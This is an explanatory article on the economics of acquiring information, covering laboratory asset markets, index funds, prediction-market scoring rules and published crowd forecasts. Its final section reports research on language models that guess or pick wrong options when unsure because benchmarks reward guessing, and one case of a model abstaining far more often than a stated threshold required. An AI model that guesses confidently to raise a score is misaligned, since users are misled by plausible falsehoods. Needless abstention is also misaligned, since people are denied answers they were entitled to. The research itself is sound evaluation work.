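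The results also depend on how people trade. Sunder's participants traded in a central market where everyone could see the prices. In a later experiment, buyers and sellers dealt privately, as in over-the-counter markets. Prices still came to reveal the information, but participants remained willing to pay for it, and paying was profitable. Private deals probably spread information slowly enough for those who paid for it to profit first.

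Most laboratory markets give traders their information for free, so they can test only whether prices pool it. Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, ran three series of such experiments, for which the theory predicted identical results. Prices pooled the information in two series, one where participants could trade a separate security for each possible outcome and one where they all had the same preferences. Prices did not pool it in the third series, which had neither feature. Grossman and Stiglitz assume that traders can work out what a price implies, but this result suggests that they sometimes cannot. Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025), in *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets*, adapt the design with a security for each outcome to two separate markets linked by uninformed intermediaries,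 again without selling information.

### Index funds and the information in prices

An index fund buys every stock on a list, usually in proportion to each company's market value, and does no research. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Passive Investing Spreads, Overall Market Becomes Less Competitive* reports that active investors' share of the US market fell from 78% in 2000 to 55% in 2019. *Powering Past Peak Passive* (2024) reports that equity index funds held more assets than actively managed ones by the end of 2023.

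In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, a shift to index funds need not make prices less informative. If some informed traders switch, the price reveals less, so research becomes more profitable and other traders take it up. This continues until the price is as informative as before, as long as the cost of research, its quality and the remaining traders' risk aversion haven't changed.

Coles, Heath and Ringgenberg (2022) tested this using the Russell stock indexes. When the index provider revises its lists, some companies gain or lose index-fund owners for reasons that have little to do with their prospects. According to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect, more index investing from 2007 to 2016 reduced Google searches about a company by 3.8%, views of its filings with the US securities regulator by 14.1% and analyst reports by 10.8%. Three measures of how efficiently the market priced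 the shares showed no change.

Sammon (2025), in *Passive Ownership and Price Informativeness*, reaches a different conclusion by measuring how much share prices anticipate companies' earnings announcements. If traders have done their research, prices should already reflect much of the news before the company publishes it. Sammon estimates that the growth of index investing over 30 years reduced the information in prices before announcements by about a quarter of its average level. This decline is about a sixth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the variation in the sample.

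These two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of information. Coles and colleagues mainly measured whether prices absorb information that is already public, for example by checking how far prices keep drifting after an earnings announcement and whether known patterns predict returns. Sammon's measure concerns information that a trader could have had only by working for it, so it is the better test of whether the market still rewards research.

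Other investors also seem to only partly replace those who leave. *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* (Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche, 2025) estimates that when some US institutional investors trade less aggressively, others trade more aggressively, but this offsets only two thirds of the change. If index funds removed enough active trading to cut the market's response to a mispriced share by 30%, the response would still be 10% weaker after other investors reacted. A weaker response to prices doesn't necessarily mean that investors do less research, but it means that a given amount of research moves prices less.

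Index funds may also change the companies they own. Buss and Sundaresan argue in *More Risk, More Information* that index funds make it cheaper for a company to raise money, so it takes on riskier projects. Its profits become harder to predict, so active investors have more to gain from studying it. They also report that companies with more index-fund owners tend to have more informative share prices. This comparison between companies doesn't rule out that prices have become less informative across the whole market, which is closer to what Sammon estimates.

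Money flowing into index funds may also discourage research into the largest companies by making it too risky for investors to act on what they learn. In a paper described in Inquire Europe's *In Case You Missed It* (2025), Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng find that these flows push up the largest companies' share prices. According to Firstlinks, an investment newsletter, the flows also make those prices more volatile, which deters active investors from betting against shares they consider overpriced.

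## Prediction markets and published crowd forecasts

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a future event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. On a stock exchange, people who trade for other reasons lose money to informed traders, and those losses pay for research. A market on whether one factory will open on time attracts few such people, so a trader who has done research may find nobody to bet against. Anyone considering his bet should also suspect that he knows more than they do. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls these the thin-market and irrational-participation problems. A sponsor who wants the forecast can solve both by subsidizing the market.

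### A score that passes from trader to trader

The market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, sets out in detail, turns a scoring rule into a market. The sponsor posts an opening probability. Anyone can then replace the current probability with another one, and he receives the score of his own report minus the score of the report he replaced. Under the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the probability from p to r receives

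b ln(r/p) if the event happens, and

b ln[(1 − r)/(1 − p)] if it doesn't.

The liquidity parameter b scales a trader's possible gains and losses. The trader can't change the score of the report he replaces, so if he trades only once, he does best to report what he believes.

Suppose b is 100, the price opens at 0.5, and a trader's research leads him to estimate the probability at 0.75. If he moves the price to 0.75, he gains 40.5 if the event happens and loses 69.3 if it doesn't, for an expected gain of 13.1 by his estimate. He has in effect bought about 110 contracts, each paying 1 if the event happens, at an average price of 0.63. The price rises as he buys, and he stops when it reaches his estimate.

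If a second trader then moves the price to 0.9 and the event happens, he receives 18.2 and the sponsor has paid 58.8 in total. She would have paid the same if one trader had made the whole move, or fifty had made it in steps, because each trader receives only the difference between his score and the previous trader's. Her loss cannot exceed 100 ln 2, or about 69.3, and it reaches that maximum if the final price is 1 and the event happens, or 0 and it doesn't.

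If the research costs 20, nobody will do it at b = 100. The sponsor has to raise b to at least 153, which increases her largest possible loss to at least 106. The post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* suggests that b should reflect how important the question is, and that she might lower it once key facts become public. Hanson shows that she minimises her expected cost by opening the market at her own belief. If she opens at 0.5 when everyone knows that the event has a 90% chance, the first trader to arrive expects to earn 36.8 (at b = 100) for telling her so.

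The logarithmic rule also lets the sponsor pay for knowledge of how events are connected. A trader may know that rain on Monday usually lasts until Tuesday without knowing whether it will rain on Monday. He can bet on rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday, and this bet leaves the price of rain on Monday unchanged. Three separate markets on rain on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, each opened at 0.5, could cost the sponsor at most 208 in total. The maximum is the same for one market on all eight combinations of rain and no rain over the three days, opened at equal probabilities.

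According to Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, companies such as Ford, Google and Chevron have used market scoring rules, as have the British and Czech governments. Some sponsors do not tie money to the score. Hanson (2016), in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, describes DAGGRE, a market on foreign events that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2013. It paid its users, about 300 a month, but not for performance. Its successor, SciCast, planned not to pay its users at all.

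### When traders hurry and when they wait

A second trader who buys the same evidence as the first also arrives at 0.75, but earns nothing because the price is already 0.75. Someone who has done no research can read that number off the screen. Traders therefore profit only from information that the current price doesn't already reflect.

Suppose the second trader has a different source, which is also right 75% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. If it agrees with the first source, he moves the price to 0.9. If it disagrees, he moves it back to 0.5. He expects to earn 9.9, less than the 13.1 he could have expected by going first.

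In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) call pieces of evidence substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known, and complements if each is worth more. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are usually substitutes. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain is likely when the two are close, and knowing only one of them isn't enough to tell whether they are.

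For a simple case of complements, suppose a rocket will launch only if its engine passes a test and the sky is clear. Each condition has an even chance, so the price opens at 0.25. An engineer knows the test result and a meteorologist knows the weather. The table gives average earnings at b = 100.

| Evidence | First to reveal it | Second to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Both traders have the same source | 13.1 | 0 |
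| Independent sources, each right 75% of the time | 13.1 | 9.9 |
| Engine test and weather | 21.6 | 34.7 |

If the engineer can trade both before and after the meteorologist, he does better by waiting for his second turn. The sponsor pays 56.2 on average in either case, but her forecast is worse while he waits. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) proves that waiting is an equilibrium for complements under the logarithmic rule. With substitutes, there is an equilibrium in which the trader with two turns reveals everything on the first. Chen and Waggoner extend the analysis to any number of traders and any order of turns. If the signals satisfy a strong form of substitutability, traders reveal what they know at the first opportunity in every equilibrium. With equally strong complements, they withhold it as long as they can.

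Whether two pieces of evidence are substitutes also depends on the scoring rule. In *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*, Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2020) consider an event with a 2% chance of happening and traders whose independent sources are each wrong 20% of the time. The next table shows the average payoff for each report under both rules, with stakes of 100.

| Report | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
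|---|---|---|
| First | 0.08 | 1.62 |
| Second | 0.21 | 1.53 |
| Third | 0.31 | 1.34 |
| Fourth | 0.26 | 1.09 |

Under the quadratic rule, one report of a rare event barely changes the score, so a trader would prefer to report after two others. Under the logarithmic rule, the first report earns the most. Sources with independent errors are always substitutes under that rule, so a sponsor who wants early information has a reason to choose it. The logarithmic rule does not help in the rocket example, and Chen and Waggoner find that for some evidence no useful scoring rule will turn complements into substitutes.

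Traders can also get stuck at a wrong price even though their combined information would reveal the right one. In an example from Galanis and Mikhalishchev, a security is worth nothing, but two traders with different information both value it at 0.57. Each would have given this estimate whatever he knew, so neither learns anything from the other's. If the first trader buys evidence that lowers his estimate to 0.36, the second can infer from the change that the security is worthless and moves the price to zero. Under the quadratic rule with stakes of 100, the first trader gains 19.9 before paying for his evidence, and the second gains 12.8 without buying any.

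Galanis and Mikhalishchev show that cheap evidence breaks such deadlocks in most markets, but not in all. Suppose an event depends on whether two facts match, and each of two traders knows one of them. If both are nearly sure that the event won't happen, neither expects more evidence to be worth even a small fixed price. The market price can then stay near zero even when the facts match and the event is certain.

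### Paying for being first or for being needed

When traders' evidence overlaps completely, they race to trade first. Schoenebeck and colleagues mention "courtsiders", who attend tennis matches and send back results a few seconds ahead of the broadcast so that others can bet on them. The US Open ejected 20 of them. The bettors profit, but the price would have been right a few seconds later without them.

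Suppose a fact is worth 100 to the sponsor, and three traders can each look for it. Every 1 a trader spends raises his chance of finding it by 3 percentage points, so spending 33.3 makes him certain to find it. The first to report the fact receives a reward of 100, and all traders who find it are equally likely to be first. In the model of Schoenebeck and colleagues, each trader then spends 33.3, so together they spend the full 100 that the fact is worth to the sponsor.

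Schoenebeck and colleagues propose that the sponsor pay each trader for his marginal contribution. She scores the final forecast and the one she would have had without his report, then pays him the difference. In this example, a trader earns 100 only if nobody else found the fact.

| | Each trader spends | Chance that someone finds the fact | Value left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first report | 33.3 | 100% | 0 |
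| Reward for marginal contribution | 14.1 | 81% | 38.5 |
| One trader works alone | 33.3 | 100% | 66.7 |

They prove that this rule leads traders to spend the amount the sponsor would choose, provided that she asks them all to spend the same amount. As the last row shows, she could do better by hiring one person, if she knew whom to hire. When early information is worth more than late, their second design compares the two forecasts at every moment and gives more weight to the moments that matter most to the sponsor. A courtsider would then earn only what a few seconds' lead was worth to the sponsor.

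To calculate the forecast without a given trader, the sponsor needs to know how strongly each trader's evidence supports each outcome, so she asks for that instead of a probability. Schoenebeck and colleagues also assume that the traders' sources are equally good and make independent mistakes, and that each trader reports once. The sponsor's total payment no longer depends only on the opening and final forecasts. If she paid the engineer and the meteorologist this way, each would receive 34.7 on average, for a total of 69.3, compared with a total of 56.2 in the market.

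### Copying the crowd's forecast

Forecasting websites such as Metaculus score each person's forecast without any trading, and many publish the crowd's forecast while the question is open. Forecasters can then easily score well by copying it. Suppose an event starts with an even chance, and every forecaster who does research gets an independent source that is right 75% of the time. Suppose also that the published forecast combines all the earlier evidence perfectly. The table uses the quadratic rule with a top score of 100.

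| Earlier sources behind the published forecast | Average score of a copier | Extra score from adding one's own research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 91.9 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 96.7 | 0.53 |

After ten people have done research, a copier scores 96.7 and an eleventh researcher 97.3. If the research costs more than 0.53, the eleventh forecaster will copy.

The platform can hide the crowd's forecast. Research then raises a forecaster's score from 75 to 81.25, however many others have done the same research. But the public has to wait for the forecast, and forecasters can't build on one another's work. Hiding can also encourage too much research. If the score measures what accuracy is worth to the sponsor, the eleventh source is worth only 0.53 to her, yet a forecaster will pay up to 6.25 for it.

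The platform can instead publish the forecast and score each person's improvement on it. A copier then gets zero. The eleventh forecaster still gains only 0.53 from research, because the platform subtracts the same amount from the copier and the researcher. But the platform no longer pays for copying, so it can afford larger stakes. If it multiplied the improvement scores by 12, the eleventh forecaster would gain about as much from research as if the crowd's forecast were hidden.

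Scoring each report by how much it improves on the previous forecast brings back the race to report first, since the first researcher earns 6.25 and the eleventh 0.53 for equally good work. Paying each researcher for their marginal contribution, meaning how much worse the final forecast would be without their report, would give all eleven 0.53 regardless of when they reported.

Real crowd forecasts rarely combine evidence perfectly, so a forecaster can also improve on them without new facts. If eight of ten independent researchers say 75% and two say 25%, the simple average is 65%, but their combined evidence implies more than 99%. Someone who notices this earns a large improvement score. The forecast becomes more accurate, but the platform has paid for a better calculation rather than new evidence.

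Metaculus combines two of these remedies when it hides early crowd forecasts and awards prizes by Peer score. The Peer score can still reward copying, because it compares each contestant with the others' average score. Suppose two contestants say 60% and 90%, and a third copies their average, 75%. The third contestant's Peer score is 2.0 if the event happens and 22.3 if it doesn't. Under the logarithmic rule, the average of several different forecasts always scores better than those forecasts do on average, so someone who copies it is sure to get a positive score. If Metaculus subtracted the score of the average forecast instead, the copier would get zero. Hiding the crowd forecast is therefore the main protection against copying, and that protection ends when the forecast is revealed.

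### Experiments in which traders buy information

In *An experimental analysis of information acquisition in prediction markets*, Page and Siemroth (2017) let participants buy information about an asset before trading it. Participants bought so much that the informed traders lost money on average after paying for it, and they didn't cut back with experience. If free-riding were the main problem, they should have bought too little. Page and Siemroth compare this to contests in which the entrants together spend more than the prize is worth. But the more information participants bought, the closer prices came to the asset's true value.

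Participants bought more information if they had more money to trade with, were less averse to risk, already held inconclusive evidence, or had less experience of financial markets. The first finding fits an earlier theoretical paper, Siemroth (2014), *Why prediction markets work*, in which wealthier traders have more reason to buy information. The last finding suggests that professionals might waste less money on information. Participants may also spend an experimenter's money more freely than their own.

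A larger experiment by Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, quoted in Macrosynergy's *Information inefficiency in market experiments*, had 240 participants in six versions that varied the price of signals and how many each trader could buy. Traders who bought more signals made more from trading but less after paying for the signals. More signals again brought prices closer to true values, but when the true value was the highest or lowest possible, prices stayed well short of it even in the best-informed sessions. Traders bought fewer signals when they could see that others were buying. They earned more when they bought a larger share of all the signals sold, as expected if signals are substitutes.

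Free-riding appears when participants can learn from one another or from a public source. In *Effects of Social Networks on Prediction Markets*, Qiu, Rui and Whinston (2014) randomly varied participants' social connections. Those with more connections were less likely to pay for outside information but performed significantly better. In *Overweighting of public information in financial markets*, Ruiz-Buforn, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2020) found that releasing a public signal in an experimental asset market reduced demand for private information and made prices less informative. A published crowd forecast is also a public signal, so it could have the same effects.

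Traders in these markets can also still earn a lot from private research. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, estimated from many market experiments that prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of what traders knew privately. A trader who copied the price would therefore have missed most of the private information, which makes copying less attractive than in the table above.

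### When free information encourages research

Expecting free information later can lead people to gather more of their own. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues explain why, and test the explanation, in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* Their participants guessed whether a jar was red or blue. Of its 100 balls, 60 had the jar's colour and 40 had the other. Everyone saw four random draws for free and could buy up to five more at a price that varied between 0 and 100 points per draw. A correct guess paid 1,000 points and a wrong one 300.

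Suppose a participant has seen three red balls and one blue, and gets no more free draws. He should put the chance of a red jar at 69%. One or two more draws can't give blue the lead, so they are worth nothing to him. He should buy draws only if each costs about 6 points or less, and then he should buy all five.

Now suppose he has seen only two draws, both red, and will see two more free draws after he decides whether to buy. He again puts the chance of a red jar at 69%. But the free draws may both be blue, and a single draw of his own would then break the tie. This possibility makes one draw worth about 15.5 points, whereas it would be worth nothing if no free draws were coming.

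Aycinena and colleagues ran the experiment with 72 students in Guatemala and 84 in the United States. When they compared different participants, 53.5% bought at least one draw if more free draws were to come, and 34.5% did if none were. When they compared the same participants across both situations, the figures were 40.8% and 31.3%. The calculation predicts only 16% and 6%, so participants overbought here too, although they had no rivals to race. The promise of more free draws did not make their guesses more accurate.

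The effect reversed when the colours were tied. A single draw was then valuable by itself, and participants who expected more free draws bought less.

The encouraging case depends on a reward that changes only when the evidence changes a decision. A V-shaped rule has this property for a forecaster whose belief is some way from the point of the V. A platform that used one could let people do their research, then show them the crowd's forecast, and then take their final answers. Under the logarithmic rule, where even a small change in belief affects the expected score, the promise of a later crowd forecast would reduce the value of research whenever the two were substitutes. In that case, the platform would do better to take final answers before showing anyone the crowd's forecast.

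## Language models tested on questions they may decline

A forecaster on Metaculus scores zero on a question he skips and can score below zero on one he forecasts badly. By contrast, most tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give zero for both a declined question and a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

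A model that doesn't know the date can respond in three ways. It can guess by naming a single date. It can hedge by listing several dates, giving a vague answer such as "in the autumn", or attaching a probability to a date. Or it can abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". The grading rule determines which response scores best.

### The best response under each grading rule

Let p be the chance that the model's best answer is right. Under right-or-wrong marking, a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. Answering therefore scores p on average, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining.

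Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. Answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only above a confidence threshold t should therefore set the penalty at

L = t/(1 − t).

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would score 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average by answering, so it should answer. At 70% it would average −0.2 points, so it should abstain. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%.

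The examiner can get the same decisions by giving partial credit for abstaining, with 1 point for a right answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. If t = 0.75, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

The best way to hedge depends on how the examiner marks a list or a vague answer. Suppose one name has a 50% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. The table shows the model's average score for each response.

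| Grading rule | Guesses the likelier name | Lists both names | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong; a list counts as wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Right or wrong; a list counts as right if it contains the answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3; a list counts as wrong | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Credit of 0.75 for abstaining; a list counts as wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Penalty of 3; half a point for a list of two that contains the answer | −1 | 0.15 | 0 |

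An examiner who accepts any list encourages long ones. In the last row, the list earns less than a single right answer would, but it is much safer. Because it earns less, it has to be more reliable. Listing two names beats abstaining only if the chance that one of them is right exceeds 86%.

The examiner can also ask for an answer together with a probability r that it is right. Under the quadratic rule, 1 − (r − x)², where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, stating r honestly gives the highest expected score. But the rule doesn't reward being right. A model with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.75 if it states r honestly, and it could score 1 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating r = 0. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of their paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make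 the same objection to measuring hallucination by calibration alone.

The examiner can fix this by adding a point for a right answer. After subtracting a constant, the score becomes x − (r − x)². A model that gives its most likely answer and its honest probability p then has an expected score of p², so it can always answer without an expected loss. An unlikely answer given with low confidence can gain or lose very little.

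This score is twice the average, over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, of a simpler score that gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining. Asking for a probability therefore tests the model at every threshold, and a user can later apply whichever threshold suits the task. A fixed penalty tests the model at only one threshold, and its expected score function is flat up to t and then rises in a straight line, like a V-shaped rule with its corner at the threshold instead of the prior. The corner's position also affects whether looking something up is worthwhile.

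Examiners of human students have used such rules for decades. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and the American AMC mathematics contests as tests that penalise errors or give credit for blanks, and the American SAT, AP and GRE as tests that once did. The SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. This put the threshold for answering at 20%, the chance of a blind guess being right, so a student who could rule out even one option should have guessed. Cautious students often left such questions blank, so their scores partly reflected their attitude to risk. The College Board, which runs the SAT, dropped the deduction in 2016, saying that simpler scoring would encourage students to give their best answer to every question.

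### Why training on true statements still produces errors

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained this way will make errors even if every statement in the text is true. Their proof links producing true statements to the easier task of recognising them.

We can use the model to sort a mixture of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the text and half random errors. We call a statement true if the model produces it with a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. This method can wrongly accept an error or reject a true statement.

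- It can accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the mixture, but the model produces this one with a probability above 1/E, so it is at least twice as common in the model's output as in the mixture.
- It can reject a true statement because the model rarely produces it. Suppose such statements make up 10% of the text. If the model is well calibrated, about 10% of its output also consists of statements it rarely produces. When errors far outnumber truths, nearly all of those are false.

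Together these give

share of errors in the model's output ≥ 2 × share of sorting mistakes − small corrections.

The corrections are small if false statements far outnumber true ones and the model is calibrated in this limited sense, as pretraining tends to make it.

No sorter can recognise a birthday that the text never mentions, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing from the text by counting those that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which the text mentions many times.

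Some errors have a different cause. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten trials, although there is only one. Models process text in chunks that usually contain several letters, which makes counting letters difficult. Invented book and article references are another exception, since most publications are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

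Hallucination is still not inevitable. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and later training can teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues therefore need a second argument to explain why models still guess after that training.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Developers use benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to choose between training methods and to advertise their models. If the benchmarks use right-or-wrong marking, a method that teaches a model to abstain will usually lower its scores, so developers have a reason to reject the method.

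Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, in which models repair faults in real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions written by experts. The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to mark replies to real users out of 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so an invented answer may still score higher than an honest "I don't know". The survey covers only headline leaderboards, and one of the organisations behind them also runs a safety leaderboard where the right answer to many questions is that nobody can tell.

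On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Ranking the two by accuracy puts o4-mini first. But when Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, which shows that GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it abstained.

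The same comparison suggests a limit to the argument. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower on accuracy, so benchmark scores don't fully determine what developers do. OpenAI also acknowledges in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), its summary of the first paper, that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

Experiments that use a grading rule as the reward in training give more direct evidence that the rule can encourage guessing. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) describe an early experiment with Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They trained some copies with right-or-wrong rewards and others with rewards that penalised errors according to a stated threshold, t. They then tested all the copies on trivia questions, using a score that gave 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong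 one and 0 for abstaining. The copies trained with penalties averaged 0.034. The others averaged −0.133, which is lower than the 0 they would have scored by never answering.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Many researchers had already proposed benchmarks that penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues also suggest stating the penalty in the question itself. They suggest that the organisers of established benchmarks adopt such questions, because a few separate tests of hallucination can't outweigh hundreds that reward guessing.

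Without a stated penalty, a developer has to guess how much errors will cost. A model tuned for a penalty of 1 will answer too often on a test with a penalty of 9, and a model tuned for 9 will abstain too often when the penalty is 1. If every question states its penalty, one model can do well at all of them by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues suggest thresholds such as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.)

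They tested this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. They also tested a simple precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table gives average scores with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Not stated, with precaution | Penalty stated | Stated, with precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
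| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

When wrong answers are penalized, the precaution raises every score whether or not the question states the penalty, so an unstated penalty would also give developers a reason to adopt it. Stating the rule helps when there is no penalty. Under ordinary marking, the precaution lowered every model's accuracy, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. When models were told there was no penalty, accuracy rose slightly, from 49% to 51% for Grok 4. But Kalai and colleagues had changed the procedure for these questions, so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

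At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution. They would have done better by declining every question.

OpenAI disputes one objection to the whole proposal, that better models will soon know nearly everything, so abstention won't matter. It argues that some questions have no available answer, however large the model and however well it searches. A model that searches and finds nothing still gains by guessing if answers are marked only right or wrong.

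A harder objection to answer is that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to abstain when a test mentions penalties and go on guessing everywhere else. Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use and could test whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. For example, an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. They reply that benchmark designers would struggle to agree on the harm of each error, whereas anyone can apply a stated penalty.

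They also acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out most kinds of hedging. A user may learn a lot from "probably 1912, but check", which this scheme has to count as either an answer or an abstention.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

The proposal works only if models can adjust to the stated rule. Kalai and colleagues found that the four models they tested generally abstained more as the threshold rose. A model following the rule would do this, but a model may also abstain for other reasons, such as the wording of the instructions.

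Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the two. The main experiment tested twelve versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from four families at three stages of training. On 500 short factual questions, Moon varied the stated threshold and whether the instructions included a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the twelve versions abstained.

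| Instructions | No rule stated | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line greatly increased abstention, while a higher threshold left it unchanged or slightly lowered it. Someone who saw only the 91% figure might conclude that the models were following the 0.75 threshold.

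A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the twelve versions were inconsistent in this way on 13.5% of questions on average, and the worst on 40%. With the line they were much more consistent, but mainly because they declined almost every question.

To test whether the models would follow the rule if they knew how likely they were to be right, Moon showed each version its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it. If the probability is 70%, for example, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means always switching when the rule requires it. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge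 their own answers with the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rate by only about three percentage points.

Moon tested no leading commercial models, and the small models tested may simply be worse at following instructions. But larger models can also depart from the rule by abstaining more often than it prescribes. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions although the stated threshold was only 10%.

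Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested models on questions where abstaining was always right. They took 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions, each with up to ten options, and removed the correct one. In the instructions, they set the score at 4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and told the model to abstain if no option was valid.

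| Model | Right on the original questions | Picked a wrong option after the right one was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% |

GPT-5 picked a wrong option 10.2% of the time even on questions it had answered correctly every time in its original tests, so not all of these errors were due to ignorance.

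Changing the penalty to 0.5 or 2 made almost no difference. This is a weak test of whether models respond to penalties, because with 4 points for a right answer, even a penalty of 2 puts the threshold for answering at only 33%. The wording of the instructions mattered much more. When they stated the penalty but didn't mention that all the options might be wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had reliably solved before, compared with 9.1% when they did mention it.

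### Applying the threshold outside the model

Developers can apply the threshold themselves instead of relying on the model to do it. They can let the model produce an answer, separately estimate how likely that answer is to be right, and show it to the user only if the estimate exceeds t. Raising t can then never increase the number of answers shown.

Terven and colleagues compared this approach with training the model itself to decide. They again used Qwen3-14B, with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. For one filter, they asked the original model whether its answer was correct and converted its reply into a probability. For the other, they trained a copy on 8,000 answers already marked right or wrong. The table shows results averaged over both thresholds. The first three columns of figures are for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and the last is for NQ-Open, which contains questions people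 typed into a search engine.

| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Average score | Average score on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best version trained to decide for itself | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Filter using the original model's confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained filter | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
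| Never answering | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the trained filter let through more answers than the simpler filter, and a smaller share of those answers were wrong. On NQ-Open, where Terven and colleagues had not adjusted any of the methods, no method did better than never answering. Automatic marking exaggerates the errors somewhat because it rejects right answers that are worded unexpectedly, but correcting a sample of the marks by hand barely changed the comparison on TriviaQA.

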